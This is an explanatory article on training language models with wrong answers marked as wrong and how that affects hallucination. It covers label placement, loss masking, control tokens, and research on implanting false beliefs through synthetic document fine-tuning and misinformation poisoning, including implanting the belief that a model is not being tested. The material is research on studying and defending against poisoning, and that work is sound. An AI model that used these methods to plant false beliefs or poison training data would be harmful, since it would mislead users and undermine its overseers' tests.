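# Training language models on wrong answers marked as wrong: effects on hallucination

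## How an error in the training data changes a model

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. It answers a question one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities it learned from a large body of writing. Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. Developers commonly try to reduce it by filtering falsehoods out of the training data or catching them in the finished answer. Another approach is to deliberately add wrong answers to the training data and mark them as wrong, or to put an admission of ignorance where the wrong answer would have been. Developers hope the model will learn to avoid such errors, or at least to correct them.

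Hallucination has no universally accepted definition, according to *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for plausible falsehoods. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) also includes text that contradicts itself or that a model fabricated without a reliable basis. The useful definition for training on marked errors is narrow, covering only false statements that a model presents as fact. A model that writes "Sydney. No, that is wrong, it is Canberra" gives a false answer but then corrects it, so the answer is not a hallucination in this sense.

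### Next-token prediction

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole text is a product of predictions, one for each token, and each prediction depends only on the tokens before it, as a course page from Calvin University explains. For a text of three words:

P(dogs, chase, cats) = P(dogs) × P(chase | dogs) × P(cats | dogs, chase)

The vertical bar means "given". Training turns this product into a penalty, the loss, by taking the negative logarithm of each factor and adding them up. For a text of n tokens:

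loss = − log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the model gave the next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. Training changes the model's parameters, the many numbers inside it, in small steps that lower the loss, which raises the probability of whatever token came next in the text. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the objective is a plausible continuation rather than a true one, and that when a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation still looks confident.

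Developers first pretrain a model by applying this procedure to a very large collection of text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the procedure on a smaller, chosen dataset. Fine-tuning data often consists of questions with answers, and developers can compute the loss on the answers alone.

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining would lead a model to make errors even if its training data contained none. They imagine a classifier that receives equal numbers of valid statements and errors, all labeled, and then has to sort new ones. They show that a pretrained model's error rate is at least about twice that of a classifier built from the same model. Misspellings are easy to sort because spelling follows patterns, but there is no such pattern for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of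 birthday facts wrong. This limits what marking errors can do, because labeling one person's wrong birthday doesn't help a model with another person's.

The bound assumes that the model is roughly calibrated. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The proof needs only a weaker, statistical form of calibration. A calibrated model can still be wrong most of the time. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to each of 365 possible birthdays is perfectly calibrated, but it will almost always be wrong if it has to name one.

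Falsehoods in the data add to these errors. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on text containing unmarked false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each targeted country. Afterwards, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. These tests compared only those two candidates, so they do not show how often a model would write "Berlin" unprompted. The effect was much weaker in indirect use. In games that used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cities, the false capital was picked 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, compared with 0.3% to 6.9% after matched training on true statements. Outside such experiments, *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) reports an apparent link between the share of training documents that support an unproven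 medical claim and a model's tendency to repeat it.

### The proposal and the worry

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, argue most directly for training on marked errors. They would include falsehoods in fine-tuning "with explicit negative labels and paired corrections", at 5% to 10% of the tokens, much as a vaccine contains a weakened pathogen. An, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, had earlier compared this kind of training to the way a student fails a mathematics problem and then learns what went wrong and how to fix it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, adds that a model never trained on wrong examples can fail to recognise common misconceptions.

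Raza and colleagues also tested the idea by fine-tuning four models on a mix of 1,611 false claims with their corrections and about 30,600 truthful question-and-answer pairs. Average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, rose from 40.1% to 52.5%, and the share of unseen false claims that the models rejected rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. However, the rejection test contained only false claims, so a model that had just become more likely to reject any claim would also have scored higher.

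The opposing concern is that a model trained to predict the next token may learn to produce the mistakes in its training data. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) write in *Physics of Language Models* that "training on data with mistakes can be dangerous" for this reason. They raised this as an objection to test, and their results on synthetic arithmetic problems largely contradicted it. Raza and colleagues nevertheless share the concern, warning that too much of this data "risks teaching the model to generate misinformation rather than reject it".

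In *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*, Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write the student's side of biology tutorials, including the student's misconceptions. The model's accuracy on one form of TruthfulQA fell from 32.9% to 23.8%. A control model trained on the tutor's side of the same dialogues scored 34.6%, which suggests that the students' replies caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

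*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) describes an experiment that supports both sides. Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned one copy of a model on right answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers, using the ordinary loss for both. As feared, the second copy assigned more probability to wrong answers and less to right ones. But scoring each option by the difference between the two copies' log-probabilities gave 81% accuracy, compared with 66% for the copy trained only on right answers. The wrong answers held useful information, but the gain came from subtracting the log-probabilities of the model trained on them. The method chooses among listed options and does not easily extend to writing text.

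### A label before the error and a label after it

Whether a mark can protect a model from the error depends first of all on where the mark stands. Take a training sequence made of a question q, a wrong answer w, the right answer r, and a label, meaning some words or a special token that declare w to be wrong. Leave out the loss on the question itself. If the label comes before the wrong answer, the loss is

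− log p(label | q) − log p(w | q, label) − log p(r | q, label, w)

If the label comes after the wrong answer, the loss is

− log p(w | q) − log p(label | q, w) − log p(r | q, w, label)

When the label comes after the error, the formula contains p(w | q), the probability of the wrong answer to the plain question. Training raises this probability directly, just as it would without the label, because the model predicts w before it sees the label. The label can still teach the model to recognise w as wrong after reading it. *Beyond URLs* (2025) describes this effect for labels at the end of whole documents, where predicting the label becomes an extra task. In that paper, a model trained on texts ending in two-digit quality scores could predict those scores very accurately.

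When the label comes before the wrong answer, the loss trains the model to give that answer after the label. The loss does not include p(w | q), the probability of the wrong answer w given only the question q, so it does not directly determine what the model does when a user asks the question without a label. But the same parameters produce both probabilities, so changing one can change the other. The size and direction of that change depend on how the model generalises.

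In this example, the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", w is Sydney, and r is Canberra. All the probabilities are made up. Before training, the model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.70, "Sydney" with probability 0.20, and something else with probability 0.10.

Suppose the training text answers a question about Australia's capital with "Sydney. That answer is wrong. The right answer is Canberra." Training might raise the probability that the model first answers "Sydney" to the question alone from 20% to 60%, which leaves at most 40% for "Canberra". It might also raise the probability that "That answer is wrong" follows "Sydney" from 5% to 90%. Only 6% of the model's answers would then give "Sydney" without marking it wrong, down from 19%. Whether the model has improved depends on whether one scores the first answer or the whole reply.

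Now suppose the text reads "A wrong answer is: Sydney. The right answer is: Canberra." Training raises the probability of "Sydney" after the label "A wrong answer is:" from 0.50 to 0.95. This could produce any of the three models below.

| | "Sydney" after the label | "Sydney" after the plain question | "Canberra" after the plain question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
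| Model A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Model C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 |

Model A has learned from the label that Sydney is not Australia's capital, and it applies this everywhere. Model B has learned to answer "Sydney" only after the label. Model C associates Australia's capital with Sydney more strongly than before, whatever text comes first. All three have the same loss on the word "Sydney" in the training text, about 0.05, so that loss does not favor A over C. A developer could teach the model the right answer to this one question by adding plain examples in which "Canberra" directly follows it, but that would not determine what the model learns about questions without such examples.

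Sonkar and colleagues found that training a model on student dialogues lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 32.9% to 23.8%. When they repeated the training with one special token before each student reply and another after it, accuracy fell less, to 29.3%.

### Loss masking

Developers can also take the error out of the loss while leaving it in the text. This is loss masking: the model reads certain tokens but gets no training in predicting them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, sort tokens into high-risk and low-risk ones, add up the usual − log p over the low-risk tokens only, and let those tokens draw on everything before them. Masking w in the sequence where the label follows the error leaves

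− log p(label | q, w) − log p(r | q, w, label)

The model still learns to recognise and correct "Sydney", but training no longer directly pushes it to say that answer. As with a label before the error, the remaining training signal does not determine p(w | q), the probability of the wrong answer given the question.

Wang and colleagues tested masking on toxic comments, which made up about 5% of the text in a late stage of one model's pretraining. The model trained with masking told toxic comments from harmless ones better than a model trained normally on the same text, and it wrote less toxic text. This is encouraging, but masking may work differently on a false answer about Australia, which is a single association, whereas toxicity is a way of writing.

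The label can also be masked. When a label comes first, its loss term, − log p(label | q), trains the model to write labels after questions, which is undesirable in a finished product. In the training of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), each text had a description of its source in front of it, and the loss excluded those descriptions after about 3.8 trillion tokens. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), a model trained with a masked marker token behaved much more safely than an otherwise identical model trained without the mask, for reasons that are poorly understood.

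Masking an error has a limited effect because each token has two roles in training. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, distinguish a token's role as a target, which the model learns to predict, from its role as context, which the model uses to predict later tokens. Masking removes only the role as target. They replaced about a tenth of the words in a training corpus with plausible wrong ones and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. Masking the loss on exactly the wrong words recovered none of the damage. Keeping the loss and attaching a signal to each wrong word, so that every later prediction could account for its unreliability, recovered about 40%.

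The wrong words in this study were not false claims, and the researchers did not measure hallucination. The text after each wrong word also continued as if the original word were still there, which affects how much harm the wrong word does as context. The researchers found that a more plausible wrong word did more harm when the continuation did not fit it, and slightly less when it did. A correction fits the error before it because its writer had seen the error, so masking may work better on corrected errors than on the text used in this study.

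### Five ways for an error to enter training

Developers have tried five main arrangements, and each treats the wrong answer differently:

- As labelled text. A document contains the false claim along with a statement that it is false. Wherever the claim comes before the statement, training raises its probability directly.
- Under a tag. A token or an instruction in front of the text announces its quality, and the developer leaves the tag out, or sets it to "good", when people use the model.
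- Before a correction. The right step follows the wrong one at once, as in retry data, and the model learns to predict both unless the developer masks the error.
- As a penalised answer. Training pushes the wrong answer's probability down, either on its own or relative to a better answer, as in preference optimisation.
- Replaced by an abstention. The developer deletes the wrong answer and writes "I don't know" in its place, so that training raises the probability of that reply instead.

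## Documents labelled as false

The simplest way to mark an error is to write at the top of a document that its contents are false. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Believe It or Not*, a study of how to make language models believe false claims. The warnings weakened belief in absurd claims but made little or no difference to belief in plausible ones.

### Synthetic document fine-tuning

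Safety researchers sometimes want a model to hold a chosen false belief, for example that nobody is testing it, so that they can watch how it behaves. Synthetic document fine-tuning implants such a belief by training the model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. They describe a world in which the claim is true, in several paragraphs with supporting details and consequences.
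2. A language model lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each kind and writes them out in full.
3. The language model then critiques and revises each document.
4. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document, mask the loss on the tag, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
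5. They fine-tune a chat model on the mixture with the usual next-token loss.

Without the tag and the web pages, the fine-tuned model is more likely to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. The researchers implanted one claim at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web documents. Each synthetic document is about 500 tokens long, so training on each claim included roughly 20 million tokens supporting it. The 24 false claims fell into four classes of plausibility, two of which depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its original training data ends.

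| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle: sounds plausible but contradicts expert knowledge | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff: a false version of a recent event | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
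| After the cutoff: an event the model has no data on | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

### How deep a belief goes

A model can repeat a sentence from its training data without believing it in any useful sense, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and maintains it when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles its response to true statements.

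One of the egregious claims was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F. To see whether a model used this claim, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. They didn't include the claim in these requests, but the answer to each would be different if ovens ran 100 degrees hotter. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the real world, and the researchers excluded answers it found ambiguous.

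The challenges were more direct. In one, the system prompt (text that a developer places before a conversation) included a statement that the model had just been trained on something false and an instruction to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a passage supporting the claim. In a third, a second model generated arguments against the claim for four turns and pointed out contradictions.

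The internal measure used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model while it processes a sentence. The researchers trained the probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claim. The implant counted as successful if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

Synthetic documents without any warning did well on all three measures, except with some of the egregious claims. Models given the same claims only in a system prompt also used them in related tasks, but often gave them up under pressure. Even after training on documents, a model's belief could be inconsistent. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse-cube law in physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a passage about it.

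Stricter probes found more differences. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to distinguish the false ones from true statements. The probes detected most of the false claims but missed all five from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. But a probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to disbelief. For instance, the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than web pages do, and the probes may have responded to that.

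### Warnings at the top of the page

Slocum and colleagues then added disclaimers to every synthetic document. The generic one stated that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the false world and identified which parts were untrue. Both reduced belief in the egregious claims but had little effect on the others.

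When the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the disclaimer and recognised the contents as false. The experiment does not show whether the models failed to apply this ability during training or applied it and learned the claims anyway.

None of three kinds of warning lowered belief outside the egregious class: a simple statement that the document was false, an announcement that it was "a fake document from Makebelievistan", and a preamble of several sentences listing the false parts. This is some evidence against the explanation that the warnings were too easy to overlook.

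They also trained on conversations, since a chat model might treat a dialogue more critically than a web page. In these conversations, which they generated, an assistant affirmed the false claim, and the training covered both the user's and the assistant's words. A warning at the start of the user's message worked slightly better than one at the start of the assistant's reply. Again, both warnings weakened only the egregious beliefs.

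In all these experiments the label came before the error, so a model could have learned to state the claim only after a warning, like Model B in the example about Australia's capital. When the claims were plausible, the models instead learned to state them with or without a warning, like Model C. Similarly, the standard procedure put a short tag before every synthetic document, but the models still asserted the claims in conversations without the tag.

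One likely reason is that the model is trained to predict thousands of pages in which bakers set their ovens to 450°F, and a general association between cakes and 450°F helps with every one of them. A rule that restricts the association to pages with a warning would predict those pages equally well, but learning it would do little to reduce the training loss. The 40,000 web pages could teach the model this rule only if they often discussed baking temperatures.

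The warnings may have worked on egregious claims because these were the hardest to implant. The probability that the model gave to the false option before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well a claim was implanted, on most measures. Extra documents also helped more with egregious claims. If a warning only slightly weakens the effect of training, the difference would show up only where training barely succeeds. With the plausible claims, 10,000 documents were already enough for high belief on direct questions, so the full set of 40,000 may have hidden a small benefit from the warnings. Repeating the experiment with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, the range in which belief usually first appears, would help to test this explanation.

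Teaching models about synthetic documents in general did not stop them from learning the claims either. Before implanting the claims, the researchers trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining synthetic document fine-tuning. These models treated the claims as true to the same degree as the others did. The original Llama model also rated the documents for most claims as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning, but it still learned from them.

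### Famous, invented and missing sources

The reputation of a claim's source is a weaker kind of label. Earlier work on implicit meta-learning, in which a model learns during training which sources to rely on, had suggested that reputation could matter. Slocum and colleagues had a language model revise their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to no particular source. Models trained on these documents believed the claims equally in all three cases.

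Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat. The drop was largest on a test in which the model reads detailed, technical descriptions of the false world and the real one and chooses which is more likely. The cause of the drop is unclear, because the rewording changed much more of the text than swapping names did and often made the documents more generic.

Consistency and clarity had a stronger influence. The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained leftover placeholders where a name should have been. Making the documents consistent and stating the claim clearly raised belief substantially, while making them look more realistic had a much smaller effect. For someone who wants to include falsehoods safely, this suggests that how directly a text supports the claim matters more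 than how respectable it looks.

### Telling the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one setup that did prevent belief. They trained a model on conversations in which the assistant affirmed the false claim, but each began with a system prompt that stated the false facts, declared them false, and told the model that it "must pretend as if these facts are true". When they removed the prompt after training, the model no longer believed the claims, regardless of their class.

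The same instruction worked less well in documents than in the chat version, the only one that blocked belief completely. When each document began with a summary of the false world and an instruction to pretend, the models did not come to believe the egregious claims at all, and they scored substantially lower on the test that compares the two worlds.

| Text before the false material | Format | States the claim in advance | Asks the model to pretend | Belief in plausible claims |
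|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic disclaimer | Documents | No | No | Little or no change |
| Disclaimer naming the false parts | Documents | Yes | No | Little or no change |
| Warning in the user's or assistant's turn | Chats | No | No | No change |
| Summary and instruction to pretend | Documents | Yes | Yes | Reduced, not prevented |
| System prompt and instruction to pretend | Chats | Yes | Yes | Prevented |

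Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend puts the model into a role, and that training then changes how the model plays the role rather than how it normally answers. Their comparison with documents that carry a detailed disclaimer supports this, because both the disclaimer and the instruction state the claim in advance, but only the instruction sets up a role. However, the evidence consists of the models' answers, so it doesn't show that role-playing and truthful answers depend on separate parts of the network.

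Another possible explanation is simpler: the model had no need to store a claim that it could read in the prompt. The size of a training step depends on how badly the model predicted the next token. For a token with probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to the score that the model gives that token is

p − 1

As an invented example, suppose that a model gives "450" a probability of 0.02 when a user asks about cakes. The slope is exactly the probability minus 1, so here it is −0.98, and training pushes the score up strongly. If a system prompt has already supplied the number and told the model to use it, the probability might be 0.95. The slope is then −0.05, and the push is about a twentieth as strong.

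Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found a similar effect in training that involved no pretending. They wrote 75 invented but plausible news items, such as a new record for the 100 metres, and fine-tuned models on questions and answers about them. The models learned a good deal from this. But when a short exchange containing the news came before the same questions and answers in training, the models learned almost nothing that they could use without it. This held for every model size tested. The researchers call the effect contextual shadowing and give the same explanation for it, that the answer is easy to predict once the news is in the context.

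The protection is not absolute. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tested a related method that trains a model to accept whatever fact its prompt contains. At the lowest of three learning rates (which set the size of each training step), the model showed no belief in the fact when answering without the prompt, but at the two higher rates it did.

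The detailed disclaimer is a problem for the simplest version of this explanation. It also summarised the false world before the document began, yet the models still learned to treat the plausible claims as true. The effect may depend on whether the prompt makes the false text predictable, and merely mentioning the claim may not be enough to do that. If a prompt states that a claim is false, a chat model should give a low probability to a reply that affirms it, so training has to change the model to fit that reply. An instruction to pretend makes the same reply likely. On this account, documents fall in between because each contains hundreds of words of detail that a model cannot predict from a summary.

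The role explanation and the prediction explanation may therefore describe the same process at different levels. To help separate them, researchers could measure the loss on the false claim under each kind of prompt before training, and check whether it predicts how much belief remains afterwards. They could also train on chats whose system prompt states the claim as a fact, with no mention of pretending. If belief still failed to form, a role would not be necessary to prevent it.

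### False text without a label

Training on unlabelled falsehoods provides a baseline for judging the effect of a label. Tian and Rizoiu's models, trained on false capitals, favoured those capitals far more in direct comparisons than in the guessing game. But a model can also pass the direct comparison and still switch to the false capital in the game. After training on 500 false statements for each country, two small models preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct comparisons. Those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games that switched from the true capital to the false one in the smaller model, and for 12 of 18 in the larger.

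The false statements also caused errors with no obvious connection to them. One model's accuracy in the game fell from 88.1% to 61.7%, but it chose the false capital only about 10 percentage points more often. In most of the additional errors, it picked some other city. This can happen when some of a model's yes-or-no answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, because the combined answers may match a third city, such as Madrid.

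The models in *Believe It or Not* carried implanted claims into related tasks much more readily. The training text may explain part of the difference. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of different prompts used to generate their 40,000 documents. More variety hardly affected the models' answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved their use of the claim in other tasks. The statements about capitals were short and followed templates. This suggests that labelled falsehoods in varied, detailed prose would be riskier than a plain list of wrong answers.

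Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them faced charges over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens, and then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Arson arrests were stated as fact in 15 of the model's 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the figure 183, so an automatic check for that number would have missed the other eight.

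Truthful training afterwards did not always undo the damage. In one experiment, false statements about capitals had replaced true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead, the corrected models won 82.7% and did not do consistently worse than models that had never seen the false statements. This is encouraging for training data that pairs each error with the truth, but it comes from three runs of one small model.

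Training on invented claims can also make a model more likely to treat other invented things as real. Sutradhar and Roger used ordinary synthetic documents to implant 25 false claims in 25 copies of a model with 8 billion parameters. They then asked each copy whether unrelated things were real or fictional, including made-up ones such as "orrenite", supposedly a mineral. The average probability assigned to "real" for the invented things rose from 0.8% to 34.3%, while confidence in real things did not fall. This may matter more for hallucination than the implanted claim itself, since a model that accepts an invented mineral as real is more likely to describe it. The documents carried no disclaimers, so the experiment does not show whether a label would have helped.

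### From 40,000 documents to ordinary training data

A developer who adds marked errors to a dataset would normally include each one only a few times. Slocum and colleagues repeated one claim across half of the training documents, and models typically came to believe it only after 2,000 to 10,000 of them. Their results therefore do not show that training once on a false statement with a warning will make a model believe it. A small number of documents is not necessarily safe, though, since 100 passages were enough to spread the story about arson.

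The experiments also fine-tuned finished chat models. In pretraining, a labelled falsehood would compete with many other texts, some of which state the truth. Fine-tuning on a single subject removes most of that competition. Using a larger model does not seem to prevent the effect. Across several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, training implanted the claims at least as strongly in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

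The generated documents also differ from most real writing about falsehoods. A fact-checking article describes a claim in order to refute it, and usually gives evidence and the correct answer. The documents in these experiments opened with a warning, then supported the claim for hundreds of words with invented studies and consistent details. Raza and colleagues instead propose short false claims, each with a correction. The failure of disclaimers is evidence against the idea that a label at the top can neutralise whatever follows, but it is weaker evidence about text that argues against the error throughout.

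*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that measuring belief is the central problem in this research, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that can be easily checked. The gravity model, for example, applied a law in one task and rejected it in another. A developer concerned with hallucination could start by measuring only how often the model states the falsehood in response to ordinary questions. Even that requires recognising the falsehood when its details have changed, as they did in the bushfire answers.

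## Tags and instructions that tell the model what kind of text follows

In *Believe It or Not*, a warning before a document rarely kept a model from learning a plausible claim, while an instruction to pretend worked better. Both came before the false material, so position alone can't determine whether a label works. It also matters whether training rewards the model for treating labelled text differently. Researchers have studied this with control tokens, meaningless strings, and instructions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

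### How a tag separates behaviour

A tag separates two kinds of behaviour if the model predicts different text after it. Training produces this only where the tag helps to predict the next word. Suppose that a training set contains many sentences about Australia's capital, of which 90% carry the tag "good" and 10% the tag "bad". "Sydney" completes 2% of the good sentences and 70% of the bad ones. (All the numbers are invented.) A model that ignores the tag can do no better than predict "Sydney" at its overall frequency:

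0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.088

A model that ignores the tag gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.088, its overall frequency, so the word adds −log 0.088, or 2.43, to the loss each time it appears in a bad sentence. A model that uses the tag gives the word a probability of 0.70 there, which adds only 0.36. Training therefore pushes the model to learn separate predictions for good and bad sentences. If the training set had no good sentences about the capital, the overall frequency would also be 70%, and using the tag would not reduce the loss.

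When people use the model, the developer puts "good" in front of every answer, and the chance of "Sydney" falls to 2%. If the developer instead lets the model write its own tags, the model starts a tenth of its sentences with "bad", and the chance of "Sydney" goes back up to 8.8%.

### Control tokens in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used such tags throughout pretraining, a method called conditional training. They split documents into segments: sentences in ordinary text and lines in code. An automatic scorer rated each segment, and the researchers put a "good" token before every segment that reached a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. They then trained the model on everything with the usual loss. To generate text, they prompted the model with the good token. Tagging each segment worked substantially better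 than tagging whole documents.

The models were small even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.32 billion tokens of training text. The three goals tested were avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information such as names and phone numbers, and following a style guide for Python code. For offensive language, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011, about one-thirteenth as high, with conditional training.

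An alternative to conditional training is filtering, which discards low-scoring documents and repeats the rest to keep the amount of training the same. Filtering performed well and beat conditional training on Python style. But on two of the three goals, it reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's predictions differed from those of a much larger model. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language benchmarks but did worse on a programming test, where filtering did better than conditional training.

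Using tags from the beginning of training helped bring the score for personal information down to 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best of the methods introduced halfway through. But the tags did not make the models safe against deliberate attack. When another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke bad output, the tagged models' scores kept rising over all ten rounds, although their scores for toxicity and personal information stayed well below those of ordinary models.

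This evidence on hallucination is indirect. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the content that a model should not imitate, but none of their scorers checked whether a sentence was true. A scorer can recognise an insult or a phone number from the text alone, but a developer would have to know someone's correct birthday to tag a wrong one.

Later work has mostly used tags for goals other than truth. Korbak and colleagues report that the developers of Google's 2023 model PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity by adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) describes a result by Allen-Zhu and Li that is more closely related to factual knowledge. Putting a fixed string in front of useful training documents made a model better at answering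 questions about them. In that study, whether documents counted as useful depended on how often documents about their subject appeared, not on whether they were true.

### Learning which tags to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model could learn on its own which of two tags to rely on. They took the names of 4,000 famous people and replaced most of them with random strings, or aliases. A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag and "xyz" the alias. The tags were also random strings, so the model could not have learned their meaning in pretraining.

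In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on 1,000 definitions under each of two tags, along with five questions and answers about each alias. Under the reliable tag, the answers always fitted the person in the definition. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". The answers under the unreliable tag never fitted the definition, so an alias defined as Socrates might have answers about someone who had lived in the United Kingdom.

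In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions, about 320 under each tag, with no questions, so the training loss did not favor treating the two tags differently. Yet when later asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those defined under the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, meaning that during ordinary training the model had learned how much to learn from later text.

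They describe the differences as "small but significant", based on 20 repetitions of the main experiment. The gap was larger when they asked directly who an alias was than when they asked about the person's life. The training loss on the definitions was practically the same under both tags, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the effect.

Even in the first stage, the model absorbed the misleading definitions to some extent despite the unreliable tag, and its answers about those aliases were slightly worse than its answers about aliases with no definition. The researchers could not explain why new definitions under a tag the model had never seen led to better answers on the direct questions than new definitions under the reliable tag. This result makes it harder to say that the model had simply learned to trust one source.

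Several details of the training changed the effect:

- **Accuracy of the tags.** When the tags were right for 95% of aliases, the model relied on them more than on the evidence from the questions. It absorbed false definitions under the reliable tag more than true ones under the unreliable tag, so a falsehood that slips through with a good label may do extra harm.
- **Position.** With the tag at the end of the definition, the effect disappeared on direct questions and was weaker on the others. This fits the earlier point that a label after an error comes too late to change how the model predicts it.
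- **Model size.** In one family of models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size. One reason is that the task requires background knowledge, such as where Socrates lived, that small models may lack.
- **Batch size.** A batch is the set of examples that the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it essentially vanished when one batch held nearly the whole dataset. Accuracy also fell across the board, so batch size may not be the direct cause.

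One possible mechanism involves gradients. The gradient of a loss, written g, is the direction in which changing the parameters raises that loss fastest, so training moves a small distance η the opposite way. After a step on a definition, the loss on a related question changes by approximately

−η (g_definition · g_question)

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and learning the definition then also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured the angle between these gradients before the second stage. The gradients of definitions under the reliable tag aligned more closely with those of their questions. Small batches are thought to favour such alignment, which would explain why batch size matters, but the researchers do not consider this settled.

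They also replaced the random strings with plain words, skipping the first stage and training a model on definitions that used "is" or "is not". Direct questions about who an alias was showed that the model had absorbed the "is" statements better, but questions about facts such as the person's country showed no such advantage.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues found that attributing a claim to a famous institution rather than an invented one made no difference to whether the model believed it. The two results are compatible because the first stage here contained about 10,000 questions whose answers showed which tag to rely on, while the documents in *Believe It or Not* gave the model nothing to check a source against.

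### How many examples a tag needs

A tag is useful for marking errors only if its meaning carries over to claims the model has not seen under it. Sutradhar and Roger measured this for a tag with the opposite purpose, which was to make a single model believe any false fact placed in the tag, so that safety researchers would not have to train a new model for each belief. In training, each document followed a tag containing the fact it supported, with the loss masked on the tag. They then put new facts in the tag and asked the model about them.

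An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. An 8-billion-parameter model did this in 9% of cases before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added an average of about 10 percentage points.

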